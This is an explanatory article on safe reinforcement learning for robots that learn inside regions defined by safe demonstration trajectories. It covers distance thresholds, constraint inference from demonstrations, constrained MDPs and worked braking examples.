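# Safe reinforcement learning inside a region defined by safe trajectories

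## What a safe set drawn from trajectories is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some errors would do damage. One family of methods begins with recordings of safe behaviour. The designer treats every situation close to the recordings as safe and all others as out of bounds. The program then learns inside that region and is penalised, stopped or corrected whenever it leaves.

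### A robot in a cluttered room

*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) illustrates its method with a robot that has to cross a cluttered room to reach a goal. The *state* describes the robot's situation at one moment, here its position, heading and speed. An *action* is a command to the wheels. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, often with some randomness, and the learning program adjusts this rule. One run of the policy from a starting point is an *episode*. It produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions up to the goal, a crash or a time limit.

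The agent receives a *reward* after each action. For navigation tasks, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, use −1 for every step that does not reach the goal and 0 for the one that does, so shorter routes score higher. Many algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 10 fifty steps ahead counts as a loss of about 6 now. A distant crash therefore counts less than a near one, which matters when the designer chooses the size of a penalty.

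To find better routes, the robot must also try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. This is called *exploration*, and it can be dangerous. García and Fernández (2014) point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that a robot exploring at random has to enter a harmful state before it can label that state as harmful. Their example is a helicopter learning to hover, which could crash repeatedly if it took random actions.

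### Recordings without a list of dangers

Often nobody can write the dangers down in advance. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, start from settings where human experts cannot formulate the constraints they obey, because those constraints are part of their skill. Someone who steers a trolley through the room every day slows down near the glass cabinet, but would struggle to say at what distance or to what speed. A computer can still record that person doing the job. The *demonstrator*, whose behaviour is recorded, may also be an existing controller or an earlier policy. García and Fernández assume a demonstrator that is safe but mediocre at the task, which leaves room for learning to improve on it.

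Recordings of this kind contain no accidents, so they don't show where the safe region ends. Quessy and colleagues' method needs both runs that reach the goal and runs in which the robot breaks the constraint on purpose, so that the program can learn the boundary. The deliberate violations are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to justify on real hardware. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) works with a dataset that has no unsafe samples and supplies the missing information as a description of the safety rule in ordinary language. A designer who has neither deliberate violations nor a rule to describe must guess where danger begins, and the simplest guess uses distance from the recordings.

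### The recipe in two formulas

Write $s_1, \dots, s_N$ for all the recorded states. A state $s$ is inside the *data-defined set* when its smallest distance to a recorded state is at most a chosen *distance threshold* θ:

$$S_\theta = \{\, s : \min_i \lVert s - s_i \rVert \le \theta \,\}$$

Picture a ball of radius θ around every recorded state. The balls overlap and form a tube around each trajectory, and the set is all the tubes together. During training the robot then receives the task reward $r$ minus a *penalty* $p$ whenever the next state $s'$ is outside:

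$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') - p \cdot \mathbf{1}[\, s' \notin S_\theta \,]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the state is the robot's position in metres, θ is 0.3, and the nearest recorded position is (2.0, 1.0). The point (2.2, 1.1) is inside the set because it is 0.22 m away, while (2.4, 1.0) is outside because it is 0.4 m away. With $p$ = 10, a step to the outside point gets a reward of −11 instead of the −1 the task alone would give. A step that takes the robot out of the set is an *exit*. The formula subtracts $p$ for every step that ends outside, so five such steps subtract 50 in total. The alternative is to end the episode at the exit, which is called *termination*.

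The second formula is also common outside this family of methods. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it as a baseline, subtracting a constant $p$ whenever the next state falls outside a safe set. The formula itself does little to determine $p$, and the paper tries both 1 and 1000.

People used boundaries of this sort before they began drawing them from data. In the classic pole-balancing problem, a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. A trial stops once the pole tilts past a fixed angle, a rule that Ainsworth and colleagues trace to Widrow and Smith. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, set the limits at 12 degrees from vertical and 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. Crossing either limit gave a signal of −1 and ended the trial; every other state gave 0. A person can pick such limits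 by hand when four quantities describe the whole system and the danger is obvious. Anderson's two-layer neural network learned to balance the pole, with an average of about 8,000 failures per run, all in simulation.

García and Fernández replaced the hand-picked limits with data. Their algorithm PI-SRL (2012) stores state-action pairs as "cases" and treats a state as known if the nearest case lies within a distance θ, and as risky otherwise. The learned emergency stops of Ainsworth and colleagues (2019) build the set from how often the demonstrator visits each state, without using distance. Leaving the set ends the episode with no further reward. More recently, Papadopoulos and Vouros trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones, which gives a graded score instead of a sharp boundary.

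### Four regions that are easy to confuse

The phrase "safe set" can refer to four different regions, and switching between them causes much confusion. Two come from the data: the states the demonstrator visited and a larger set around those states. The other two depend on the physics of the task and would be the same even without recorded data.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines these physical regions precisely. It starts with a set of *failure states*, such as collisions, that the system must never enter. A state is *recoverable* if some sequence of actions from it avoids failure forever, and the *viability kernel* is the set of all recoverable states. Once a trajectory leaves the kernel, it will fail in finite time whatever the controller does. The region outside the failure set is larger than the kernel because it also includes states from which failure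 can no longer be avoided.

A small example shows how all four differ. A robot drives along a corridor towards the top of a staircase, and its state is its distance to the edge and its speed. Its brakes can slow it by at most 0.5 m/s each second, so at speed $v$ it needs $v^2$ metres to stop. The demonstrator drove at a steady 0.5 m/s from 3 metres away, started braking at 0.75 metres and stopped 0.5 metres from the edge. We set θ to 0.4 and weight a difference of 1 metre the same as a difference of 1 m/s when measuring the distance between states.

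| Distance to edge | Speed | Visited by the demonstrator | In the data-defined set | Recoverable | Not yet failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.0 m | 0.6 m/s | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5 m | 0.8 m/s | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3.0 m | 1.5 m/s | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s | no | no | no | yes |

The middle row shows the problem. At 0.8 m/s the robot needs 0.64 metres to stop and has 0.5, yet this state is only 0.39 from the recorded state where the demonstrator began to brake. A robot that speeds up where the demonstrator braked can reach it without exiting the set. It first exits a few centimetres further on, when the fall is already certain. A learning program can learn from later penalties that this state is bad, but only after visiting it.

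The opposite error occurs at 3 metres and 1.5 m/s. The robot could stop with 0.75 metres to spare, but the method penalises this state because the demonstrator never drove that fast. Papadopoulos and Vouros treat the safety of states outside the demonstrations as uncertain, which is a weaker claim than calling those states unsafe.

The corridor set lacks a property that control theory calls control invariance. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, call a set *control invariant* if from every state in it some permitted action keeps the system in it. If such a set contains no failure states, a controller that always picks such an action is safe for ever. The distance formula does not guarantee control invariance. García and Fernández assume a similar property, that their stored policy, started from any known state, only ever reaches known and harmless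 states.

The viability kernel itself would be a better choice, but the designer usually lacks the knowledge needed to find it. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses penalties because the kernel is unknown without a model of the system. Schoellig and colleagues note that even with a model, the standard grid computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A state also belongs to the kernel if any policy could keep the system safe from there, even though the trained policy may not. The robot at 3 metres and 1.5 m/s is recoverable, for example, but a policy that brakes one second late sends it down the stairs. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, therefore define a *feasible set* for each policy, the states from which that policy stays safe for ever.

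### What "hard" can mean

Writers on safe reinforcement learning often describe a boundary or a constraint as hard, and they mean at least three things by it.

In the weakest sense of "hard", membership in the set is yes-or-no, so a state one centimetre outside is penalised as much as a state three metres outside. The two-formula recipe is hard only in this sense. It penalises exits but doesn't forbid them, so a robot will leave the set if it gains more than the penalty by doing so. Suppose the best route inside the set takes 40 steps at −1 each, and a shortcut takes 25 steps, one of which ends outside. With $p$ = 10 and no discounting, the shortcut scores −35 against −40, so the best policy under the modified reward leaves the set. With $p$ = 20, the shortcut scores −45, so the best policy stays inside. Massiani and colleagues prove that for deterministic systems, under mild conditions,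 some finite penalty on *failure* is always large enough to make the best policy safe, but a penalty on failure is different from a penalty on exits from a set drawn around data.

In a stronger usage, "hard" means that the designer accepts no violations in any episode. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) formalizes this as a zero probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The requirement applies to the finished policy. The paper assumes that training happens in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm, so a method can be hard in this sense and still reach unsafe states many times during training.

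A *safety filter* prevents violations by checking each action the policy proposes and changing any that would lead somewhere unsafe. Schoellig and colleagues describe a version that looks for a planned path from the proposed action into a small region known to be safe. If the filter finds one, it leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the action that allows such a path. The safety guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the filter's model of the system is.

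Much of the field works with something softer than any of these, the *constrained Markov decision process*. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) The constrained version adds a cost $c$ for undesirable events and a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

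Here π is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its possible trajectories. The budget limits only that average, so a policy can meet it while individual trajectories still break the rule, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out. For example, without discounting, a robot exactly meets a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode if it takes none in nine of every ten episodes and 250 in the tenth. Wagner and colleagues cite 25 as a typical threshold in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. They accept such budgets for wear or battery use, but not where a single violation would be catastrophic.

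The penalty recipe is closely related to Lagrangian methods for constrained problems. Let the cost be 1 whenever the next state is outside the data-defined set. If rewards and costs share the same discount factor, the penalised return is the ordinary return minus $p$ times the expected cost. Apart from the sign convention, this is the combined objective that *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) identifies as the basis of those methods. Lagrangian methods fix the budget and adjust the multiplier during training until the policy meets the budget. In the penalty recipe, the designer fixes the multiplier and finds out afterwards how often the policy leaves the set.

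A small enough budget begins to act like a prohibition. The probability of visiting an unsafe state at least once is never greater than the expected number of visits, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 visits per episode limits the chance of any visit to at most 1 percent. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the two kinds of constraint. A budget of zero permits no violation, because costs cannot be negative and therefore cannot cancel each other. But some policy must be able to meet that budget, and no policy can do so for a robot that is half a metre from the stairs and moving at 0.8 m/s.

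## What safe trajectories show about other states

A safe recording shows that the states in it are safe, but not whether any other state is. The demonstrator may have avoided a state because it is dangerous, skipped it because it leads nowhere useful, or never tried it. In the corridor example, the data include neither the state at 1.5 m/s three metres from the stairs, which is recoverable, nor the state at the same speed half a metre away, which is not.

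Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the possible forbidden sets that are consistent with safe trajectories on a 5×5 grid. Each cell is either safe or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible sets at the start. One safe trajectory cuts the number to 262,144. Four cut it to 256, because eight cells are still unvisited and each could be safe or forbidden.

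Statistical fitting alone does not show which other states are safe. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if any set of state-action pairs can be forbidden, the best fit always forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. This is a data-defined set with θ at zero. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) reviews earlier methods, some of which label states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, though the demonstrator may simply have had no reason to go further. To do better, the designer has to add something that the recordings do not contain. The distance rule adds smoothness, the assumption that nearby states are similarly safe, and the methods below add other things.

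### A cheaper route left unused

Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator was good at minimizing a known objective, such as path length. If a better route existed and the demonstrator did not take it, it must have been forbidden. Their program samples better trajectories that have the same start and goal and obey the robot's known dynamics, and it marks each one as containing at least one forbidden state. On the grid, this reduces the 256 remaining candidates to 3. The program cannot rule out any more because no better trajectory passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

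Knowing that a long trajectory contains at least one forbidden state reveals little about which state is forbidden. Keeping most of the demonstration fixed and varying only a short stretch narrows the possibilities. If moving a single point improves the route on the task's objective, the point's new position must be forbidden. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) uses short segments for the same reason.

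Chou and colleagues prove that if one step moves the system by at most Δx, their reasoning can identify with certainty only those forbidden states that lie within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region. Path length also reveals little about long straight walls, because no shortcut crosses only one of their cells.

Scobee and Sastry turn the same idea into probabilities. They model a demonstrator who usually, but not always, picks high-reward trajectories. With a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs, an allowed trajectory ξ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

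$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all allowed trajectories. Forbidding more trajectories shrinks $Z$ and makes the observed ones more probable. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability while removing no demonstration.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 20 steps through a gap or in 22 steps around a cabinet, at −1 per step, and ten recordings all go around. If both routes were allowed, the model would give the longer one a probability of 0.12 each time, and ten in a row a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. Forbidding the gap raises this to 1. Now suppose the route through the gap takes 26 steps instead of 20. Ten recordings of the 22-step route would then have a probability of 0.83 even if both routes were allowed, so they are only weak evidence that the gap is forbidden. The model can therefore be used to distinguish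 a route that was probably forbidden from one that may have gone unused because it was longer. Distance from the recorded states is not enough to make this distinction.

Scobee and Sastry avoid forbidding everything by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the fit barely improves. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, this greedy procedure found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other cells as forbidden. It also needs clean data, because a single demonstration that crosses a forbidden state rules out that constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative way to avoid forbidding too much, which is to penalize the size of the forbidden set.

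The assumption of a near-optimal demonstrator fits badly with much of the work in this field. García and Fernández's mediocre demonstrator, for example, may take a longer route out of habit. Chou and colleagues allow for this if the designer can bound how far from optimal the demonstrator might be. Suppose the demonstrator took 40 steps and did not use a 25-step shortcut. If the demonstrator's route is at most 50 percent longer than the shortest safe route, the shortest safe route takes at least 40/1.5 ≈ 27 steps, so the shortcut must be unsafe. If the demonstrator's route could be twice as long as the shortest safe route, the bound drops to 20 steps, and the shortcut could be safe or unsafe.

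In a recent version, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn the robot's dynamics from the safe demonstrations instead of assuming a known model. They then perturb the demonstrator's actions for a few steps inside the learned model, and score each variation by its reward over those steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come. They treat any variation that scores higher than the original as an imagined unsafe example. They prove that such a variation must break the constraint somewhere if the demonstrator was optimal and both the model and the estimate are exact. The training also includes a term based on the equations that a constrained optimum must satisfy.

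In four simulated mazes, the recovered forbidden region overlapped the true one by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe policies, reached 0.43. On a simulated four-legged robot with a blocked area, the resulting policy violated the constraint on 15 of 1,000 steps, compared with 82. The main weakness is that the learned model has to predict correctly what happens away from the demonstrations, where it has no data, so part of the original problem remains as uncertainty about the dynamics.

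*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under idealised conditions, these methods infer the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failure states alone. A competent demonstrator who avoids collisions also avoids every state from which a collision is certain. Forbidding those extra states would not have changed the demonstrator's behaviour, so the recordings fit either set equally well.

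This helps a designer who wants a boundary for training, because the machine then leaves the region before harm is certain. But the region depends on the machine that made the recordings. The corridor robot, moving at 0.9 m/s one metre from the stairs, needs 0.81 metres to stop. A robot with brakes half as strong needs 1.62 metres, so a boundary learned on the first robot would let the second one fall.

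### Mixtures of safe behaviour

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the demonstrator was good at the task, and they do not need to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. They assume instead that the designer can list the *features* on which safety depends, such as speed or closeness to another car, and that each unknown constraint limits a weighted sum of these features.

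Their method, CoCoRL, describes each policy by its discounted feature totals, averaged over episodes. Take two features, time near the glass cabinet and time near the stairs. Demonstrator A scores (4, 0) and demonstrator B scores (0, 2). A robot that tosses a coin at the start of each episode and then copies A or B scores (2, 1). Let φ be the unknown weights and ξ the unknown limit. Both demonstrators were safe, so φ·(4, 0) ≤ ξ and φ·(0, 2) ≤ ξ. Therefore

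$$\varphi\cdot(2,1) \;=\; \tfrac12\,\varphi\cdot(4,0) + \tfrac12\,\varphi\cdot(0,2) \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi \;=\; \xi$$

The argument does not depend on the values of φ and ξ. It also holds for every other mixing proportion, any number of constraints, and any policy that reaches the same totals by whatever means. With more demonstrators, the safe region becomes the *convex hull* of their scores, the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

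A policy that scores (3, 1.5) lies outside the hull. A rule with weights (1, 2) and a limit of 4 is consistent with the recordings, and under it both demonstrators would be exactly at the limit while this policy would score 6. Even a policy that scores (1, 0.5), with less time in both places, is outside, because a linear rule can also require a minimum. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set anyone can guarantee is safe without further assumptions.

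The experiments tested the method in grid worlds and at a simulated road junction. In one driving test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, but the learned constraints also kept the car safe when it drove straight ahead. Every policy the optimiser found inside the hull was safe. Sometimes it found none, and the car then used a fallback controller that kept it stationary before the junction. The method needed around 200 demonstrations to achieve high returns.

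The hull contains averages over whole policies, so the argument does not apply to single states. If one safe path passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, a path halfway between them hits the tree. The guarantee also limits only averages, like the budget in a constrained Markov decision process. However, if one feature counts collisions and every demonstrator scored zero on it, every policy in the hull also scores zero and never collides. This works only if the designer already knew to count collisions. When the designer estimates the scores from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds only up to a margin of error and with high probability.

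### Failures on record

Examples of failure remove much of the guesswork. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) train a neural network on both positive and negative examples. A state-action pair is positive if the robot can still recover after the action, and negative if failure is inevitable. For each state, the network produces limits on the action. During learning, a small optimisation step replaces any action outside those limits with the nearest one inside them.

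In the first experiment, a person steered a dot through a simulated maze 500 times, which gave 7,228 positive pairs. The dot could stop at once, so an action was harmful only if it made the dot hit a wall or fall in the hole on the next step. The program found such actions by trying moves in different directions along each recorded path. It also reversed the recorded steps and labelled the reversals negative, bringing the total to 15,994 negative pairs. With the learned limits, reinforcement learning earned higher rewards at both the start and the end of training.

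Going back the way one came usually wastes time, but in this maze it is not dangerous. Labelling the reversed steps as negative examples helps the dot reach its goal, but it also mixes useless steps with unsafe ones, which failure data should help tell apart. A designer who wants a safety boundary would do better to leave such examples out.

The full algorithm, CERES, starts without demonstrations and collects both kinds of example during training. It therefore has to fail in order to learn, and it must be able to return the robot to chosen earlier states, which is much easier in a simulator than on a real robot.

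### SafeQIL: resemblance as a graded score

Papadopoulos and Vouros have none of these aids. In the setting of their 2026 algorithm, SafeQIL, the rewards are visible, but there are no recorded failures, no list of safety features and no assumption that the demonstrator was optimal. The algorithm relies on resemblance, which its classifier, the *discriminator*, scores as a probability φ(s). In effect the reward becomes

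$$R = \varphi(s)\, r(s,a) + (1-\varphi(s))\,\log \varphi(s)$$

A state that looks fully familiar earns the ordinary task reward. As φ falls, a penalty gradually replaces that reward. The natural logarithm of φ is −0.1 at φ = 0.9 and −4.6 at φ = 0.01.

The second part of the design limits the *Q-value*, the program's estimate of the total future reward after taking an action in a state. Unfamiliar states can acquire Q-values that are far too high, which would draw the robot towards them. For each unfamiliar state, SafeQIL finds the closest demonstrated state, uses the value of continuing from there as a ceiling, and pushes the Q-value down when it exceeds that ceiling. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove a related inequality for a yes-or-no judgement of safety, but say it is not guaranteed to hold for the probabilities that the algorithm uses.

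SafeQIL was trained on 40 keyboard-controlled human runs for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table gives average reward and safety cost per episode, with three repetitions of each experiment. The plain learner is the SAC algorithm, trained without a safety term. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | SafeQIL reward / cost | VICRL reward / cost | Plain learner reward / cost | Human reward / cost |
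|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL lowered the cost by 30 to 92 percent compared with the plain learner, but its cost still exceeded the common budget of 25 on every task. The human runs (last column) had no safety cost at all, and on three of the four tasks they also earned more reward than the policy trained on them. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost varied so much between repetitions (70 ± 73) that the average means little.

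It is also hard to tell how much the ceiling contributes. Removing it on the goal task changed the cost from 34 ± 3 to 29 ± 14, so the cost varied more between runs, but the average did not get worse.

One likely source of error is that the discriminator treats demonstrated states as one class and all states from the policy's own runs as the other, although many of the latter are harmless. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) instead labels the demonstrations safe and leaves the policy's runs unlabelled, as a mixture of safe and unsafe states that training must separate.

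### What to record

A state can be safe only because of what the demonstrator did next. At 0.75 metres from the stairs and 0.5 m/s, the corridor demonstrator braked. Holding that speed for one more second would have left 0.25 metres, which is exactly the stopping distance. A set built from states alone includes this state but doesn't show that braking is about to become urgent. Recording the action adds that information, but the same data must then cover more dimensions. Logging actions takes little effort, even if the first version of the boundary ignores them, and Zhang and colleagues' method needs them to learn its dynamics model.

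Papadopoulos and Vouros object to methods that judge a trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps. If every step scores 0.99, a run of 100 steps scores 0.37 and one of 500 steps less than 0.01, so long runs look unsafe however good they are. Pooling the states from all runs avoids this, but it loses their order and which run each came from, which matters for rules that limit a total over the whole run. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, label whole trajectories good or bad by their accumulated cost and reward. They prove that a policy that never produces bad trajectories meets the cost limit, even when the only available information is which runs broke the rule. Pooling can't be undone, so it is sensible to store trajectories whole and pool their states later if needed.

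**One demonstrator or several.** People with different goals visit different places, which enlarges Lindner and colleagues' hull and gives Chou and colleagues' method more unused shortcuts from which to infer constraints. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) also looks for one constraint shared by several tasks, and requires the expert to be safe only on average. These methods all depend on the demonstrators obeying the same rules. A skilled driver's fast approach may be safe only for that driver, and Qadri and colleagues' result means that changing the machine also moves the boundary. The record of each run should therefore include the driver, the machine and the destination.

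*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks tasks whose start and goal points are close to a region believed to be unsafe, so that the next demonstration closely follows the region's edge. Such demonstrations reveal the most about the boundary but leave the demonstrator the least room for error.

A recording that stops with the robot half a metre from the stairs at 0.8 m/s contains no accident, even though the fall is already certain. Pham and colleagues therefore choose a number of steps $n_s$ and count a pair as positive if the run continued for more than $n_s$ steps after it without failure. In a run that crashed, only the last pair is certainly negative, and the pairs shortly before it are uncertain. The last pairs of a run that reached its time limit are also uncertain.

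To sort the uncertain pairs, a second policy starts from the states they led to and tries only to stay safe. If it stays safe for $n_s$ steps, the pair and everything before it in the run become positive. If it can't do so within a set number of attempts, the pair and everything after it become negative. Testing the middle of the uncertain stretch each time halves the number of pairs left to sort.

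The number of steps $n_s$ has to cover the longest delay between the point of no return and the harm. In the corridor, a robot at 1.5 m/s that brakes a moment too late goes over the edge almost three seconds later, so at ten steps per second $n_s$ should be at least 30. The negative labels are less certain than the positive ones, because repeated failure may only mean that the second policy is not yet good enough.

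People often keep successful runs and delete the rest. Scobee and Sastry analyze the effect of this when outcomes are partly random. Suppose a robot crosses a narrow ledge 100 times and falls 10 times, and the operator keeps only the 90 successes as demonstrations. The ledge then looks safe in the recordings and ends up in the middle of the data-defined set. The 10 deleted runs were the only evidence that the ledge is dangerous, so the log should at least record how many attempts failed and where they began.

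## Choosing the distance and the threshold

The designer has to decide how far a state can be from the stored recordings and still count as safe. This requires a distance measure between states and a value for the threshold θ. Together, these choices reflect an assumption about how quickly safety can change from one state to its neighbours.

### A cart in front of a wall

A cart rolls along a track towards a wall at the 10-metre mark. Its brakes slow it by 1 m/s each second, so from speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop. From position $x$ it can avoid the wall only if

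$$x + \tfrac12 v^2 < 10$$

The left-hand side is the point where the cart would stop if it braked now. One recording contains the state (8 m, 1.5 m/s), from which the cart would stop at 9.125 m.

Suppose θ is 1, and a difference of 1 metre counts the same as a difference of 1 m/s. The state (8 m, 2.5 m/s) is then exactly 1 away from the recorded state, so it belongs to the data-defined set. But from this state the cart can't stop before 11.125 metres, so it hits the wall.

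The largest safe threshold at this recorded state is the distance to the nearest doomed state, meaning one from which even full braking is too late. The doomed states begin at the curve $x = 10 - v^2/2$. The squared distance from (8, 1.5) to a point on that curve is

$$\left(2 - \tfrac12 v^2\right)^2 + (v - 1.5)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $v^3 - 2v - 3 = 0$, whose only real solution is $v$ ≈ 1.89. The nearest doomed state is therefore about (8.21 m, 1.89 m/s), and its distance from the recording is about 0.44. A threshold of 1 is too large because it is more than twice this distance.

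If speed is measured in km/h instead, the recorded 1.5 m/s becomes 5.4 and the dangerous 2.5 m/s becomes 9. The two states are then 3.6 apart, so a threshold of 1 excludes the fast one. But it still includes another dangerous state, (8.9 m, 5.4 km/h), which is 0.9 away and from which the cart could stop only if the track were at least 10.025 metres long. Changing the units narrows the ball in speed but not in position.

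In these units, the largest safe threshold at the recorded state is about 0.80. A designer who applies that threshold to a log in m/s would admit the state (8 m, 2.25 m/s), which is 0.75 from the recorded state and leads to a collision. A value of θ can therefore be interpreted only with its units and scaling.

### Dividing the margin by the sensitivity

The cart calculation generalises. Let $m(s)$ be a *safety margin*, a number that is positive when the state is recoverable. For the cart it is the gap between the stopping point and the wall, $m = 10 - x - v^2/2$. Suppose also that $m$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Mathematicians call $L$ a *Lipschitz constant*. If a state $s$ is within θ of a recorded state $s_i$, then

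$$m(s) \;\ge\; m(s_i) - L\theta$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever θ is below $m(s_i)/L$, so every state in the ball is recoverable.

At (8 m, 1.5 m/s) the margin is 0.875. The cart's margin changes at a rate of at most $\sqrt{1+v^2}$, which is 2.24 for speeds up to 2 m/s, so the rule allows a threshold of 0.875/2.24 ≈ 0.39. This is slightly below the true limit of 0.44 because the rule uses the maximum rate of change everywhere. If the designer wanted one constant $L$ for all speeds up to 5 m/s, it would be 5.1 and the threshold would drop to 0.17.

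The margin also differs from one recorded state to the next. If a demonstrator once came to rest at 9.9 metres, the margin there was 0.1 and the rule allows only 0.045. A single θ has to suit the recorded state with the smallest margin, which makes the set needlessly thin elsewhere. Giving each recorded state its own radius avoids this, but the designer must then estimate the margin at each one.

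The threshold must also allow for a delay, because the agent acts in steps and detects an exit only after it has happened. Suppose the cart can also accelerate at 1 m/s² and the agent acts ten times a second. Near the recorded state, one step of full acceleration reduces the margin by up to 0.36. For the first state outside the ball to be recoverable as well, θ has to be below (0.875 − 0.36)/2.24 ≈ 0.23. Without this allowance, a backup policy that takes over at the exit may be too late.

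Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, apply the rule to a robot whose dynamics are unknown. In each experiment they measure the smallest value that a safety quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, reaches during the whole run. A statistical model turns these measurements into a lower bound $l$ that holds with high probability. The algorithm then adds a new pair of policy settings $a'$ and starting state $x'$ to its safe set only if some pair $(a, x)$ already in the set satisfies

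$$l(a,x) - L_a\lVert a-a'\rVert - L_x\big(\lVert x-x'\rVert + \mu\big) \ge 0$$

where μ allows for rounding the state to a grid. Taking the minimum over the whole run is important. A cart two metres from the wall has the same clearance at any speed, but only a slow cart keeps some of that clearance until it stops.

Most designers who start from recordings know neither $m$ nor $L$. The formula for the cart's margin requires the position of the wall and the strength of the brakes, and a designer who knows both can compute the recoverable states directly, without a distance rule. On a real vehicle, the stopping point also depends on the load, the tyres and the floor.

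The usual way to estimate $L$ is to compare many pairs of states and take the steepest change. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) point out that this gives only a lower bound, since a steeper pair may be missing from the sample. For the cart, recordings at speeds up to 1.5 m/s can show a rate of at most 1.8, while the true rate at 2.5 m/s is 2.7. An estimate that is too low is dangerous because it makes the threshold too large.

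*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) considers a known constant a reasonable assumption because several methods can estimate one from data. But *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a tight value may be hard to estimate in advance. The warning seems more relevant here, because a careful demonstrator mostly visits calm states and the steepest changes tend to occur elsewhere.

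### Four ways to measure distance

The table compares four measures of distance from the recorded state (8 m, 1.5 m/s). For the third row, we assume standard deviations of 2.3 m for the recorded positions and 0.4 m/s for the recorded speeds.

| Measure | 8 m, 2.5 m/s (hits the wall) | 8.9 m, 1.5 m/s (hits the wall) | 6 m, 2.5 m/s (can stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and m/s | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.24 |
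| Metres and km/h | 3.60 | 0.90 | 4.12 |
| Each variable divided by its standard deviation | 2.50 | 0.39 | 2.65 |
| Difference in stopping point | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0 |

Under every measure except the last, the only safe state is the furthest from the recording, so no threshold on those measures can include it without including the other two.

Raw Euclidean distance is the simplest choice. García and Fernández use it but acknowledge that it does not suit many problems, and they limit their tests to tasks where it had already worked. Besides the trouble with units, it gives wrong results for angles. Headings of 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, but subtracting them gives 358°.

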